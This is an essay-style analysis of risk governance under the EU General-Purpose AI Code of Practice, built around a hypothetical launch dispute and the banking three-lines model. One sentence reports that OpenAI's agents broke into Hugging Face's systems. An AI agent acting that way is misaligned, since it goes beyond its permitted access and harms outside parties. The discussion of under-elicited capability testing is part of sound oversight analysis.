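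Under Measure 4.1, this kind of doubt counts against the launch. When a company determines whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that allows for flaws in its tests. The Code's examples include under-elicitation, where testing brings out less than the model can do. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. If the company's Framework treats the tier as reached at 40 per cent, that settles the question. If the Framework gives no number, the executives will have to choose one with the launch date in mind. A score just under the line might still require action, because Measure 4.2 also applies when a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable.

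A model that has reached a higher tier can still go on the market once the company has that tier's safeguards in place and has determined that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Asking the Head of Research for computing power

The risk executive wants to repeat the test with 160 challenges, which would halve the statistical uncertainty. She needs all four kinds of resources that Measure 8.2 lists: people, money, information and computing power. Nobody on her team has written hacking challenges professionally, so she needs money to hire a specialist. She also needs the results of earlier tests, and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because a model that has learned to refuse hacking requests may fail challenges it could otherwise solve.

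She has to ask the Head of Research for computing power. The repeat would take 2 per cent of the company's chips for six days. He is using them to train the next model, and he offers to let her use them after the launch.

That offer isn't good enough under the Code. Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give evaluation teams compute budgets that allow for long runs and re-runs. But the duty falls on the company, and neither the appendix nor Measure 8.2 identifies who must provide the compute. The board oversees the allocation, but it doesn't meet again for five weeks. The Head of Research needn't be acting in bad faith, since interrupting a training run is expensive. Still, he can decide how thoroughly the risk executive tests his own model, because the presumption that bars her from running research doesn't stop him from rationing the compute she needs.

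A sensible board would settle this when it approves the annual budget. It could reserve a share of the chips for the risk executive. Researchers could use these chips when she doesn't need them, but would have to return them within a few hours when she does. If she needs more than the reserve, the chief executive could decide within a day. Standing access to training records and unreleased models would save her from having to justify each request. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes a criterion that the risk officer has the staff to do the job, which matters, but even good testers can't test much without chips.

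The risk executive mainly lacks time. It isn't on the list in Measure 8.2, but Appendix 3.4 requires it and gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Two weeks is only ten business days. The Head of Product could argue that the risk executive is only repeating an existing test, and the Code doesn't require companies to redo parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. But the risk executive's team has to write and debug 120 new challenges, so the launch should probably be postponed.

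### What the owners have to do

Suppose the chief executive postpones the launch by two weeks, the Head of Research gives up the chips, and the model solves 83 of 160 challenges. The company now treats the tier as reached.

Its Framework, which again follows METR's template, requires two safeguards at this tier. Customers must prove their identity before using the model's advanced hacking abilities, and the company must protect the model's weights well enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing them. The Head of Product is responsible for the identity checks. The Head of Research owns the risks of an unreleased model, so he has to get the security department to protect the weights.

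The protection is already late, because the template requires it before a company develops a model at this tier. The Code requires companies to forecast when their models will reach a tier, and this company's Framework wrongly gave next spring, so nobody had planned for the protection.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if the risk is acceptable. The Head of Research therefore also has to find out whether the company's engineers may keep using the model while its weights are still vulnerable to theft, and whether he may train it further. The Code doesn't say who in the company gives the order to stop.

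### The launch meeting

A week before the new launch date, the identity checks work, but protecting the weights will take another month. The Head of Product proposes launching on time and finishing the security work afterwards. He points out that a rival already sells a model that scores higher, and argues that this one would therefore add little to the danger.

Some Frameworks cover this argument in what are usually called marginal-risk clauses. These typically let a company relax its safeguards when another company has released a comparably dangerous model without those safeguards. The AI Office addressed these clauses at a meeting with signatories in July 2026. According to the German trade-press article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), it accepts them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure, so raising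 the argument in a company meeting isn't enough.

The risk executive says that the risk isn't acceptable until both safeguards work. The chief executive is inclined to launch.

If the Framework clearly requires both safeguards, the company must implement both, because Measure 1.2 of the Code obliges it to implement what its Framework describes. But the Framework needs only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier. If it promises "strong protection" for the weights, the chief executive can claim that the present protection is strong, and the outcome of the dispute then depends on who decides.

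The Code doesn't specify who in the company makes the release decision. Commitment 4 requires the company, as a signatory, to determine whether the risks are acceptable and to proceed only if they are. Commitment 7 requires it to tell the AI Office how it made the decision, but doesn't identify anyone who has to approve it. None of the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 comes with an express power to stop a release.

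The risk executive comes closest to having a veto if her duty to conduct risk assessments is read broadly, so that she also determines whether the risk is acceptable. Even then, the chief executive could give that determination to someone else, and the company would lose the presumption without necessarily breaching Measure 8.1.

The company should have resolved this in its Framework, which has to describe who is responsible for assessing systemic risk. That assessment includes determining whether the risk is acceptable, so a Framework that assigns responsibility only for testing is incomplete. Deciding to launch is a separate step, and the Code doesn't expressly require the Framework to name who makes that decision. It does require the Framework to describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision.

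### Whether to give the risk executive a veto

In this meeting, the chief executive and the Head of Product want to launch, and the risk executive objects. The chief executive is her boss, and the Framework is vague enough for him to interpret it as allowing a release. A veto would let her block the launch despite his view.

A permanent veto would also have drawbacks. Owners might treat her silence as permission, and all the pressure to launch would fall on her. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the risk officer as someone who advises, oversees and is responsible for the risk process, but doesn't own the risk. A permanent veto comes close to ownership. It wouldn't make her responsible for product development, which the presumption forbids, because stopping a launch isn't the same as running a product.

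A temporary hold would avoid most of these problems. If she objects in writing, the launch waits until the risk committee has heard her and the owners and decided. The owners still have to make their case, and she can't block a model forever. The committee would take part in a decision it is supposed to oversee, which is tolerable if such disputes are rare. The five outside directors who don't sit on the committee could review those decisions once a year.

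A hold helps only if she is willing to use it, so the split depends on Measure 8.3, which requires companies to ensure that the people with the four responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". One sign of a healthy culture, under the Measure, is that staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk. At this company, that could mean the tester who ran the challenges can tell the chief executive directly what she saw, and the minutes record any disagreement.

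Another sign is that incentives discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. If everyone at the company got a bonus for launching the model this quarter, including the risk executive and her six testers, keeping them apart from research and product would achieve much less. The company could leave launches out of their targets. The word "balanced" applies to the risk executive too, since someone whom nobody blames for delays may find it easy to object to everything.

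### What "confirmed" means

The closest thing to an approval rule in the Code is the definition of "confirmed" in its glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A Framework or Model Report is confirmed once it "has received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". Company law may add some requirements, but the company writes most of these procedures itself. If they require only the chief executive's signature, that signature is enough. The Framework must describe how the company determines that an update is confirmed, so the AI Office can at least see which approvals the company requires.

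In this example, the company needs an update. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and the company had defined none above the current one. It has to add a higher tier and correct its forecast. The chief executive could use the same update to weaken the safeguards at the current tier.

It isn't clear whether the chief executive could change the acceptance criteria just before the launch. The Measure on creating a Framework requires the company to confirm it two weeks before a model goes on the market, but the Measure on updating a Framework doesn't repeat this deadline. METR also dropped a requirement to define the acceptance criteria in advance when it adapted its template from the third draft of the Code to the final text, which helps the chief executive's case a little. However, the deadline would be nearly useless if a company could meet it with a strict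 Framework and then rewrite the document the night before the launch. The better view is that changes to the criteria for this model also have to meet the deadline. In any case, the company has to explain the change in the changelog, and it would be hard to justify dropping a safeguard that isn't ready.

The approval rule covers only documents, so a company can confirm its Framework without anyone having approved the launch. The Code uses the word "confirmed" in its deadlines for the Framework, Framework updates and Model Report updates. The first Model Report is due by the time of the launch, but the Code doesn't expressly require anyone to have approved that report.

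### Who hears about it, and who checks afterwards

The Code doesn't require the company to tell the AI Office about the test result when it comes in, or to get the AI Office's consent before launching. Even an interim Model Report has to give the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable and describe how it made the decision. An honest description would mention the risk executive's objection, but the Code doesn't expressly require this.

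The findings of outside evaluators are harder to leave out. The new model is more capable than the company's earlier ones, so the company can't treat it as similarly safe and skip independent external evaluation. It may skip that evaluation only if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Model Report has to include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether and how their input informed the decision.

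No rule determines when the risk committee hears about the result, so its members could first learn of it from the Model Report, after the launch. The company should require the risk executive to tell the committee's chair on the day a test suggests that a model has reached a new tier, and the chair should be able to call a meeting at short notice.

The outside firm can check all this later. It could compare the minutes of the launch meeting with the description in the Model Report, find out how long the risk executive waited for her chips, and ask when the committee first heard. The company also has to assess its Framework at least every 12 months after a launch and list every time it didn't follow the Framework, with the reasons. If it launched the model before protecting the weights, that launch may belong on the list. Executives who persuaded themselves that the protection was strong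 enough will probably leave the launch out, so the outside firm should draw up its own list before reading the company's.

The company may have to revisit its decision after release. In its Model Report, it has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office explained at the July meeting that analysis of how people use a model can be part of monitoring after release and feed into the risk assessment. If the Head of Product's data show that customers are getting round the identity checks, the company has to update the report and determine again whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company may have to restrict or withdraw a model that customers are already using, and the risk executive and the chief executive could have the same argument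 again.

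## What the Code takes from the three-lines model of risk management

The roles in that launch dispute resemble those at a large bank. When a bank considers a risky loan, the lending department owns the risk, a separate risk department questions its figures, and internal auditors later check whether both did their jobs. The board oversees all of them. The lenders, the risk department and the auditors are the three lines in what risk managers call the three-lines model. The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 match this model closely, but their purpose is to protect people outside the company, whereas companies mostly use the model to protect themselves.

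### How the model spread

Nobody is sure where the three-lines model came from. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, suggested something similar in 1999. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl.

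Widespread failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Afterwards, supervisors paid more attention to Chief Risk Officers and boards' risk committees and began to recommend the three-lines model, which became popular. According to the trade-press article *The three lines of defence*, the model was a core recommendation in the Basel Committee's 2011 principles on operational risk, partly because it would help supervisors see who in a bank was responsible for a risk. The AI Office has a similar interest in Commitment 8, because it needs to know whom to question when a company's safeguards fail.

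Schuett concludes that most listed companies now use the model. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent said that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 per cent said so, as did 96 per cent of those at financial institutions. Both surveys probably overstate how widely the model is used, because they asked people who work in one of the three lines, and the first left out respondents who didn't know the model.

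### The 2013 and 2020 versions

The best-known early version of the model is in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. According to the summary in CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*, its lines were operational management, the risk management and compliance functions, and internal audit. The IIA didn't count boards, external auditors or regulators as lines. It discussed the board's role in a section headed "Before the Three Lines", and external auditors and regulators in another section after the three lines.

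In July 2020 the IIA published a new version and dropped "of Defense" from the name. The IIA (2020) explained that decisions about risk are "as much about seizing opportunities as" about defence. It had reviewed approaches to governance worldwide and collected comments from more than 2,000 people and organisations. The IIA's new paper describes these roles:

- **Governing body:** usually the board. It answers to stakeholders for the organisation, decides how much risk to accept, and delegates the work to managers.
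- **First line:** people who provide products and services to clients and manage the risks of doing so.
- **Second line:** people who give the first line "complementary expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge" in managing risk.
- **Third line:** internal audit, which gives managers and the governing body independent assurance and advice.
- **External assurance providers:** outsiders who add assurance to satisfy regulators, or because managers or the governing body ask for it.

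The lines in this version are roles rather than departments, so a team, or even one person, can have both first-line and second-line duties. The IIA regards risk staff as part of management, so they are never fully independent of it, whoever they report to. For internal audit, by contrast, the governing body hires and fires the head, approves the audit plan and can meet the head without managers present. Measure 8.1 leaves all of these arrangements to the company. The IIA says the governing body is logically a line too, but that numbering it would have caused confusion.

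On 8 July 2026, the IIA (2026) replaced its 2020 paper with a new statement aimed mainly at boards. The statement keeps the model's core structure, as Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. It also reaffirms that a head of internal audit who takes on second-line work needs safeguards for the audit function's independence. An AI company that asks its chief auditor to run risk assessments as well would need these safeguards, because the auditor would be assessing their own tests.

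### The Commission's own Chief Risk Officer

The EU uses the model to manage its own financial risks. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/369* (2025) dates from 21 February, less than five months before the Code came out. It covers the EU's loans, guarantees and debt, all of which could lead to losses for the EU budget. The Commission departments that run these operations are the first line, a Chief Risk Officer is the second, and the Internal Audit Service is the third. The Commission kept the older name, "three lines of defence", and described the model as standard practice in financial risk management.

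The Chief Risk Officer develops the risk rules, monitors how the departments apply them, and independently assesses the risks. The officer can't also authorise the operations or keep the accounts. The officer reports directly to the Commissioner responsible for the budget and isn't subordinate to the head of the budget department. Departments should consult the officer on acts concerning the operations, respond to the officer's advice, and explain what they have done about it.

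Independent experts wrote the Code, so the Decision doesn't show where they got their ideas. The Decision is still a useful comparison for the risk executive in Measure 8.1, who has a similar job. A signatory could copy two protections from it that the Code leaves out, a reporting line above the chief executive and a duty on the heads of research and product to reply to the executive's advice. In the launch dispute, a duty to reply in writing would at least have forced the Head of Product to explain why unfinished security work was good enough.

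### Schuett's version for AI companies

Schuett's 2022 article was, as far as he knew, the first concrete proposal for applying the three-lines model to companies that develop AI. He put research and product development in the first line. At a big technology company, the lowest level of responsibility would lie with the manager of an AI product, or of the AI part of a larger product. At a research lab, it would lie with the senior researcher in charge of a project. Above them would be managers of broader areas, such as gaming or reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and then the executive responsible for product development or research. Schuett advises against splitting this top responsibility between executives, because that can dilute it.

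His second line consists mainly of the risk management team, led by a Chief Risk Officer, and the legal and compliance team. Lawyers can also belong to the first line. Those who only write opinions support the people who make the decisions, but those responsible for ensuring compliance are part of what the second line should monitor.

Schuett is more hesitant about teams that work on technical safety, ethics or policy. They could take on second-line duties, but he thinks companies should generally avoid this because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. This advice is hard to follow under the Code's presumption, because a department of lawyers and conventional risk managers couldn't test whether a model helps people make pathogens. The risk executive needs safety researchers, who would have to accept that their results can delay a launch.

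Schuett gave the third line to internal audit. Big technology companies already had audit teams in 2022, and he suggested that they assign part of the team to AI rather than create a separate one. Research labs usually had no internal auditors and would need to appoint at least one person. An ethics board could help if it were independent of management. Schuett also wants the auditors to assess how the company has implemented the three lines, which under the Code would mean checking how it has implemented Commitment 8.

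At the time, he found no sign in public documents that big technology companies or medium-sized labs had adopted the three-lines model, although the big companies' practices resembled it in some ways.

### How the Code lines up with the model

| Responsibility in the Code | Place in the three-lines model | Schuett's choice for an AI company | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | First line | Research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge | Head of Research, Head of Product |
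| Support and monitoring | Second line | Risk team under a Chief Risk Officer; legal and compliance team | Chief Risk Officer; Vice President, Safety & Security Framework |
| Assurance | Third line, plus external assurance providers | Internal audit, possibly with an ethics board | Chief Audit Executive, Head of Internal Audit, sub-committee |
| Oversight | Governing body, which has no number | Board, with its audit and risk committees | Risk committee, audit committee, independent council |

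The idea that the Code's drafters borrowed from the three-lines model is an inference. Commitment 8, the Code's recitals and the statement the Chairs issued with the Code don't mention the model. In its summary of the October 2026 report, the European Commission describes the three measures under Commitment 8 as reflecting best practices from other safety-critical industries, but doesn't name the model.

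The inference that the Code draws on the three-lines model is strong. All four of the Code's responsibilities have a counterpart in the model, and some of the wording matches. The IIA lists "support" and "monitoring" among the second line's tasks, and both the IIA and the Code have assurance providers report on whether risk management is adequate. Schuett describes operational managers as working in a "cascading responsibility structure", and the Code uses the same phrase about them. He may not have coined it, so the match doesn't prove that the drafters had read him.

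The drafters could also have taken the pattern from banking rules without looking at the IIA's papers. They already used the banking term "management body", and supervisors promoted the three lines most actively in banking. By 2025 the pattern was also common in work on AI safety. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* include an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee.

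The match is useful because a company can hire people who already know the model from banking or insurance. It can also mislead them, because a company could follow the IIA's version faithfully and still not qualify for the presumption.

### Separate people, and a risk executive who runs the tests

The IIA allows companies to combine first-line and second-line roles, but the Code's presumption of compliance applies only if they are separate at executive level, except in SMEs and SMCs. A large AI company whose Head of Research also supervises its risk managers could therefore follow the Three Lines Model without qualifying for the presumption.

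The Code's stricter rule seems right. According to the Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit*, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three-lines model had failed in banks partly because the lines were blurred and the revenue-earning front line dominated. An AI company racing to launch a model has the same imbalance.

The Code's presumption also assigns risk assessments to the risk executive. In Schuett's version, the first line identifies risks and estimates how likely and severe they are, while the second line helps and challenges the first. The IIA is less definite, listing "testing" and "analyzing" among possible second-line tasks but leaving responsibility for managing risk with the first line. The Commission's own Chief Risk Officer assesses risks independently, so the Code's approach isn't unusual by the standards of financial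 regulation.

The arrangement has more serious consequences at an AI company than at a bank. A bank's lenders and its risk department can both estimate the chance that a borrower will default and check their estimates against years of repayment data. A test for a new dangerous capability may have no such record to check against. If the risk executive's team designs a poor test, the Head of Research may have no better one, and the product launches with everyone believing the same wrong result. Internal auditors and outside reviewers therefore have more errors to catch than in the usual three-lines model.

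The Code also leaves "challenge" out of the second line's job. The IIA lists it alongside support and monitoring, while Commitment 8 mentions it only under risk culture. The omission probably matters little in principle, because monitoring is pointless if the monitor can't object. But a risk executive who works with a timid chief executive and an impatient Head of Product would be better off with the word in her job description.

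### Outsiders and optional auditors

The IIA's model gives oversight to the governing body, the highest body in the organisation. The Code also lets a company give it to an independent council. Schuett, by contrast, considered placing ethics boards in the third line, where they would advise and report to the directors. An independent council has only the powers its company gives it, so it may lack the powers of the IIA's governing body, such as deciding how much risk to accept and appointing the chief auditor.

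The Code's use of outside reviewers for assurance departs much less from the three-lines model. The IIA's 2020 version already includes external assurance providers and lets internal auditors take their work into account. Schuett treats outside audits as a complement to internal ones because outsiders may lack context, may not have access to sensitive research, and usually see the company at only one point in time. The Code's presumption similarly combines the two.

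Internal auditors are optional under the general duty in Measure 8.1, whereas the IIA has the governing body establish an internal audit function. However, the IIA acknowledges that not every organisation has to have one, and as an association of internal auditors it has an interest in recommending them. Since the Code still requires somebody to provide assurance, the difference matters mainly when a company gives the job to an executive who would be reporting on colleagues.

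### Whose losses count

The usual three-lines model is about an organisation's own objectives. The IIA defines a control as an action that manages risk and makes it more likely that "established objectives and goals will be achieved", and it defines internal auditing as helping an organisation "accomplish its objectives". IIA Netherlands' *Statements of Position* (2026) keeps this focus on boards, managers and organisational objectives. Even the Commission's Decision focuses on the organisation itself, because it covers risks to the EU's own finances.

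Systemic risk falls mainly on people outside the company that made the AI model. A cyber-attack using the model may shut down hospitals that have never bought anything from the company. The company could lose customers or face lawsuits, but its losses may be tiny compared with the hospitals'.

Suppose a company worth $200 billion expects to make $2 billion from launching a model. Its risk executive correctly estimates that the launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost other people $10 trillion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss from the disaster is at most $0.2 billion (1/1,000 of $200 billion), and a board that considers only the company's money would value the launch at $1.8 billion or more. The expected cost to other people is $10 billion, five times what the company expects to make, so the launch is not worthwhile if the board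 also counts their losses.

This company can launch even when all three lines work as intended. The Head of Product keeps the risk within the limit the board set, the risk executive measures it accurately, the auditors confirm that the measurement is sound, and the directors get a truthful report. Separating these roles helps the board learn what the risk is, but it doesn't determine how much risk the company may impose on others.

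One good defense of the three-lines model is that a company's interests often coincide with the public's. Schuett gives the example of litigation, where a company that wants to avoid being sued has a reason to prevent accidents. The threat of a lawsuit works best for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. A biological attack carried out with an AI model's help would be rare, investigators might never learn which model the attackers used, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

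Banks are a more favourable case. A bank's collapse hurts depositors and the wider economy, but shareholders' money absorbs the losses first, so a risk department that protects the bank also protects depositors to some extent. An AI company can harm outsiders while its own accounts look healthy. For example, OpenAI's agents damaged another company when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI had to work out afterwards that its own models were responsible.

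The three-lines model also doesn't prescribe any particular objective. The IIA counts the public among an organisation's stakeholders and wants objectives to match "the prioritized interests of stakeholders". A company could therefore put avoiding catastrophe before profit, and the three lines would serve that objective just as well. This flexibility is the best reason for the drafters to have used the model. But the IIA leaves the prioritising to the governing body. In most companies shareholders choose that body's members, and the people who would suffer from a systemic risk have no vote.

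The Code addresses part of this problem by specifying which risks must be managed. Owners have to manage "the systemic risks stemming from their models", regardless of how those risks affect the company. A company can't satisfy Measure 8.1 with a risk department that looks only at lawsuits and reputation. But the company still writes its own criteria for which systemic risks are acceptable. Although it has to justify these criteria to the AI Office, an executive used to thinking about the company's losses may make them too lenient without noticing.

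Schuett observed in 2022 that risk teams at big technology companies were mostly concerned with business risks, and that their internal auditors often neglected societal ones. These habits are likely to persist. If a Chief Risk Officer from such a team ranks risks by their expected cost to the company, a copyright lawsuit that would probably cost $500 million ranks above a small chance that the model helps someone make a pathogen. That ranking is correct for business risk, but following it would send the best staff to the wrong problem. The company needs a separate list that ranks systemic risks by the harm to people outside it.

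The Code also requires auditors to question the board's risk limits, which few auditors have much practice in doing. Under the IIA's definition, assurance involves comparing something with "established criteria". If those criteria are the board's own limits, an auditor could find the company's processes adequate even when the limits are reckless.

This makes outsiders more important under the Code than in a bank. Owners, risk staff, auditors and directors may all receive shares or bonuses that rise in value after a successful launch, but an outside council or reviewer doesn't have to. A company that wants its council to represent the people at risk should choose members who own no shares in it, though the Code probably doesn't require this.

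Some critics of the three-lines model have proposed adding outsiders as a fourth line. Schuett describes a version by Arndorfer and Minto for financial institutions, in which supervisors and external auditors work closely with internal audit. He also reports the objection that more lines would make the model too complicated. Measure 8.1 doesn't include the AI Office among its levels, but the company has to send the Office its Framework and Model Reports, so the Office's staff can do part of what a fourth line would do. They are also the only people in the arrangement who have to consider the hospitals, and they can question a risk limit that everyone inside the company finds reasonable.

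## Evidence on whether separating the lines reduces risk

Banks have used the three-lines model longest, so most of the evidence on whether it works comes from them. A study of one part of the structure says little about the rest, so it helps to keep three claims apart:

- **A strong risk officer makes a company safer.** In the Code, this is the executive who holds support and monitoring.
- **A separate audit function makes a company safer.** In the Code, this is the core of assurance.
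- **The whole structure makes a company safer.** This is the claim that matters most for Measure 8.1, which asks for all four responsibilities at once.

Researchers have studied risk officers far more than the rest, and their results conflict.

### Banks with strong risk departments did better in the crisis

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) examines whether US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) took less risk if they had strong and independent risk departments. It uses hand-collected information on how the 74 largest listed companies organised their risk management to build an index of its strength. Companies that scored high in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. High scorers also had lower overall risk between 2000 and 2008, after adjusting for factors such as size, profitability and the chief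 executive's pay.

The later journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers 1995 to 2010 and reaches the same conclusion. High scorers had lower tail risk (the risk of very large losses). During the crisis, they also had fewer bad loans and better returns.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose Chief Risk Officer reported directly to the board had significantly better stock returns and return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most of the usual measures of good governance, such as the independence of the board, made no significant difference, and some were associated with worse results.

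Measure 8.1 of the Code doesn't require the risk executive to report to the board, so on this evidence the drafters left out the feature that best predicted which banks would do well. But the study covers one crisis, and a bank that loses less in a crash may have earned less in the boom before it.

### Why well-run banks may both have strong controls and fail less

Neither result shows that the risk department caused the better outcome. A bank with a cautious board will probably hire a strong risk officer, and it will also turn down dangerous loans. If researchers compare this bank with a reckless one, they will attribute the effects of the board's caution to the risk officer.

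Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between banks, such as a conservative tradition, but not of differences that change. If a new chief executive sells the riskiest assets and strengthens the risk department in the same year, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The study also looked at cases where a bank strengthened its risk department after similar banks had done so. A bank may follow its peers for reasons that have little to do with its own risk, so these changes are a better test than ones it chose freely. The test is still imperfect, because all these banks may have been reacting to the same danger.

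The bias can also run the other way. A bank that knows it is taking more risk has more reason to hire a risk officer, so the officer will look useless or even harmful. Researchers can't easily tell which effect is larger from a study that relies on banks' own choices.

### What happened when the law required a risk officer

In 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the financial crisis. The Act and the rules that followed required listed banks above a certain size to have a risk committee on the board, and the largest to have a Chief Risk Officer as well. Some of these banks had neither and would probably not have acted without the law, so the change is much weaker evidence of how cautious they were than a voluntary one would be.

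In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) tested both requirements on 94 listed US banks between 2005 and 2015 by comparing banks that the law forced to change with those that already complied. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

| | Risk committee | Chief Risk Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Assets above which the rule applied | $10 billion | $50 billion |
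| Banks above that size in both 2010 and 2014 | 52 | 23 |
| Already complied when the Act passed | 38 | 19 |
| Had to change | 14 | 4 |
| Effect on risk, relative to the banks that already complied | None that was statistically significant | An increase, equal to 23 per cent of the median bank's risk |

Risk fell at all these banks after the Act, but it fell no faster at the banks that had to add a committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks just under the $10 billion threshold with banks just over it, and again found no significant difference.

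I wouldn't put much weight on the increase in risk after banks appointed a risk officer, because it rests on four banks. The banks that already had an officer had seen their risk rise more during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards, which makes the four look worse by comparison. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the increase was no longer significant. They couldn't check the result by comparing banks on either side of the $50 billion line, because only three qualified. Balasubramanyan and colleagues reported the same problem in a 2023 summary of their work.

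The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, also finds no evidence that either requirement has a causal effect. This is weaker than evidence of no effect, because only 14 banks were forced to comply in one test and 4 in the other, so the study could easily miss a modest benefit.

### Having a risk officer and having a strong one

These studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues count a bank as having a risk officer if an executive has the word "risk" in their title. Ellul and Yerramilli use an index of six variables about the risk officer and the board committee, and they also count other executives as risk officers, such as a chief lending officer with company-wide duties. By that definition, every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compare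 strong risk functions with weak ones, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues compare banks that have a risk officer with banks that don't.

The two findings are consistent if appointing a risk officer has little effect by itself but the power the officer holds has a large one. The Dodd-Frank study couldn't test this directly, because public documents didn't show whether a bank's risk officer had the right experience or reported to the risk committee, as the law required. The study offers two possible explanations for its result. Banks may have appointed officers without giving them any power, or closer attention to risk may have led some banks to cut it and others to take more, leaving the average unchanged.

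Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarise two other studies with similar findings. Hines and Peters (2015) looked at financial institutions that set up risk committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008, and concluded that the committees' effect was largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks took on more risk after they hired a Chief Risk Officer, judging by their use of derivatives between 1995 and 2010. The researchers attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be careless.

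More frequent mentions of risk are also weak evidence that separating the lines reduces it. The word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in a bank's filings in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but a summary from the business school Drexel LeBow reports that the increase was unrelated to the new committees and officers.

A company that appoints a risk executive to gain the presumption of fulfilment under Measure 8.1 is more like the four banks that the law forced to act than the banks that chose strong risk departments. Under the Code, a title alone is not enough, but most of the features that the successful banks shared, such as access to the board, are up to the company.

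Some newer research examines what boards do rather than whom they appoint. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies, looks at "risk appetite" practices, in which the board states in advance how much risk the bank will accept. Banks that adopted them performed significantly better. The risk tiers and acceptance criteria in an AI developer's Framework are the nearest equivalent. The banks chose these practices after regulators intervened, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the chance that well-run banks were more likely to adopt them.

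### Whether a separate audit function helps

The evidence on internal audit is more favourable but narrower. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* cites studies on internal controls and fraud, and a survey by Carcello and colleagues (2020) of the heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany. The study compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company, and found that managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk.

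Comparing units inside one company is a good design because the units share the same directors and culture. But the result here is about managers' perceptions rather than the company's losses. Auditors also tend to pick the riskiest units, and a unit having an unusually bad year will probably improve even without an audit.

The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013) found that supervisors' expectations for banks' internal audit were well established before the financial crisis, and that practice in this area was relatively sound. Since the crisis happened anyway, a good audit function can't be enough when the risk department is weak. However, the review also found that no country specifically expected auditors to assess a firm's risk management as a whole, so auditors may have done their job well when the job itself was too narrow.

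According to Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, auditors at the Swiss bank UBS found weaknesses in the controls of the trading desk that dealt in US mortgage derivatives, but took several months to finalise their report. The delay proved critical, and losses on those derivatives almost brought the bank down. An AI company that trains a new model every few months would have even less time to wait for its auditors, so the head auditor should be able to warn the overseers before the report is finished.

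### Whether the whole structure helps

The three-lines model as a whole has the weakest evidence, even though supervisors recommend it. In 2022, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest was a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, which found that companies following first-line and second-line practices more closely had better financial results. That finding doesn't cover audit, and financial results don't measure safety. Surveys of how many companies use the model don't show whether it reduces risk either.

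In *Three Lines of Defence: A Robust Organising Framework, or Just Lines in the Sand?*, Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) call the model's effectiveness "untested". They report the argument that spreading responsibility over several groups reduces accountability, and ask whether the model gives a false sense of security. They add that firms' controls receive little outside validation, so a bank's own description of its three lines may be the only evidence that they work.

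The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had already concluded in 2013 that the lines had failed in banks, partly because they were blurred. Arndorfer and Minto describe in more detail how they fail:

- The first line earns money by taking risks, and banks paid its staff mainly for financial results.
- Risk departments report to the board on paper, but deal with senior managers from day to day and gradually adopt their views.
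- Risk staff often earn less and know less than the people they are supposed to challenge.
- Internal auditors decide what to examine with a risk assessment of their own, and if that assessment is poor, they examine the wrong things.

Their clearest example is Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale who held unauthorised positions for more than a year. The back office and the risk department noticed irregularities and made several inquiries, but he gave them false answers and nobody challenged him forcefully enough. All the lines were in place, and one of them asked the right questions, but its staff lacked either the knowledge to recognise the answers as false or the standing to insist on better ones.

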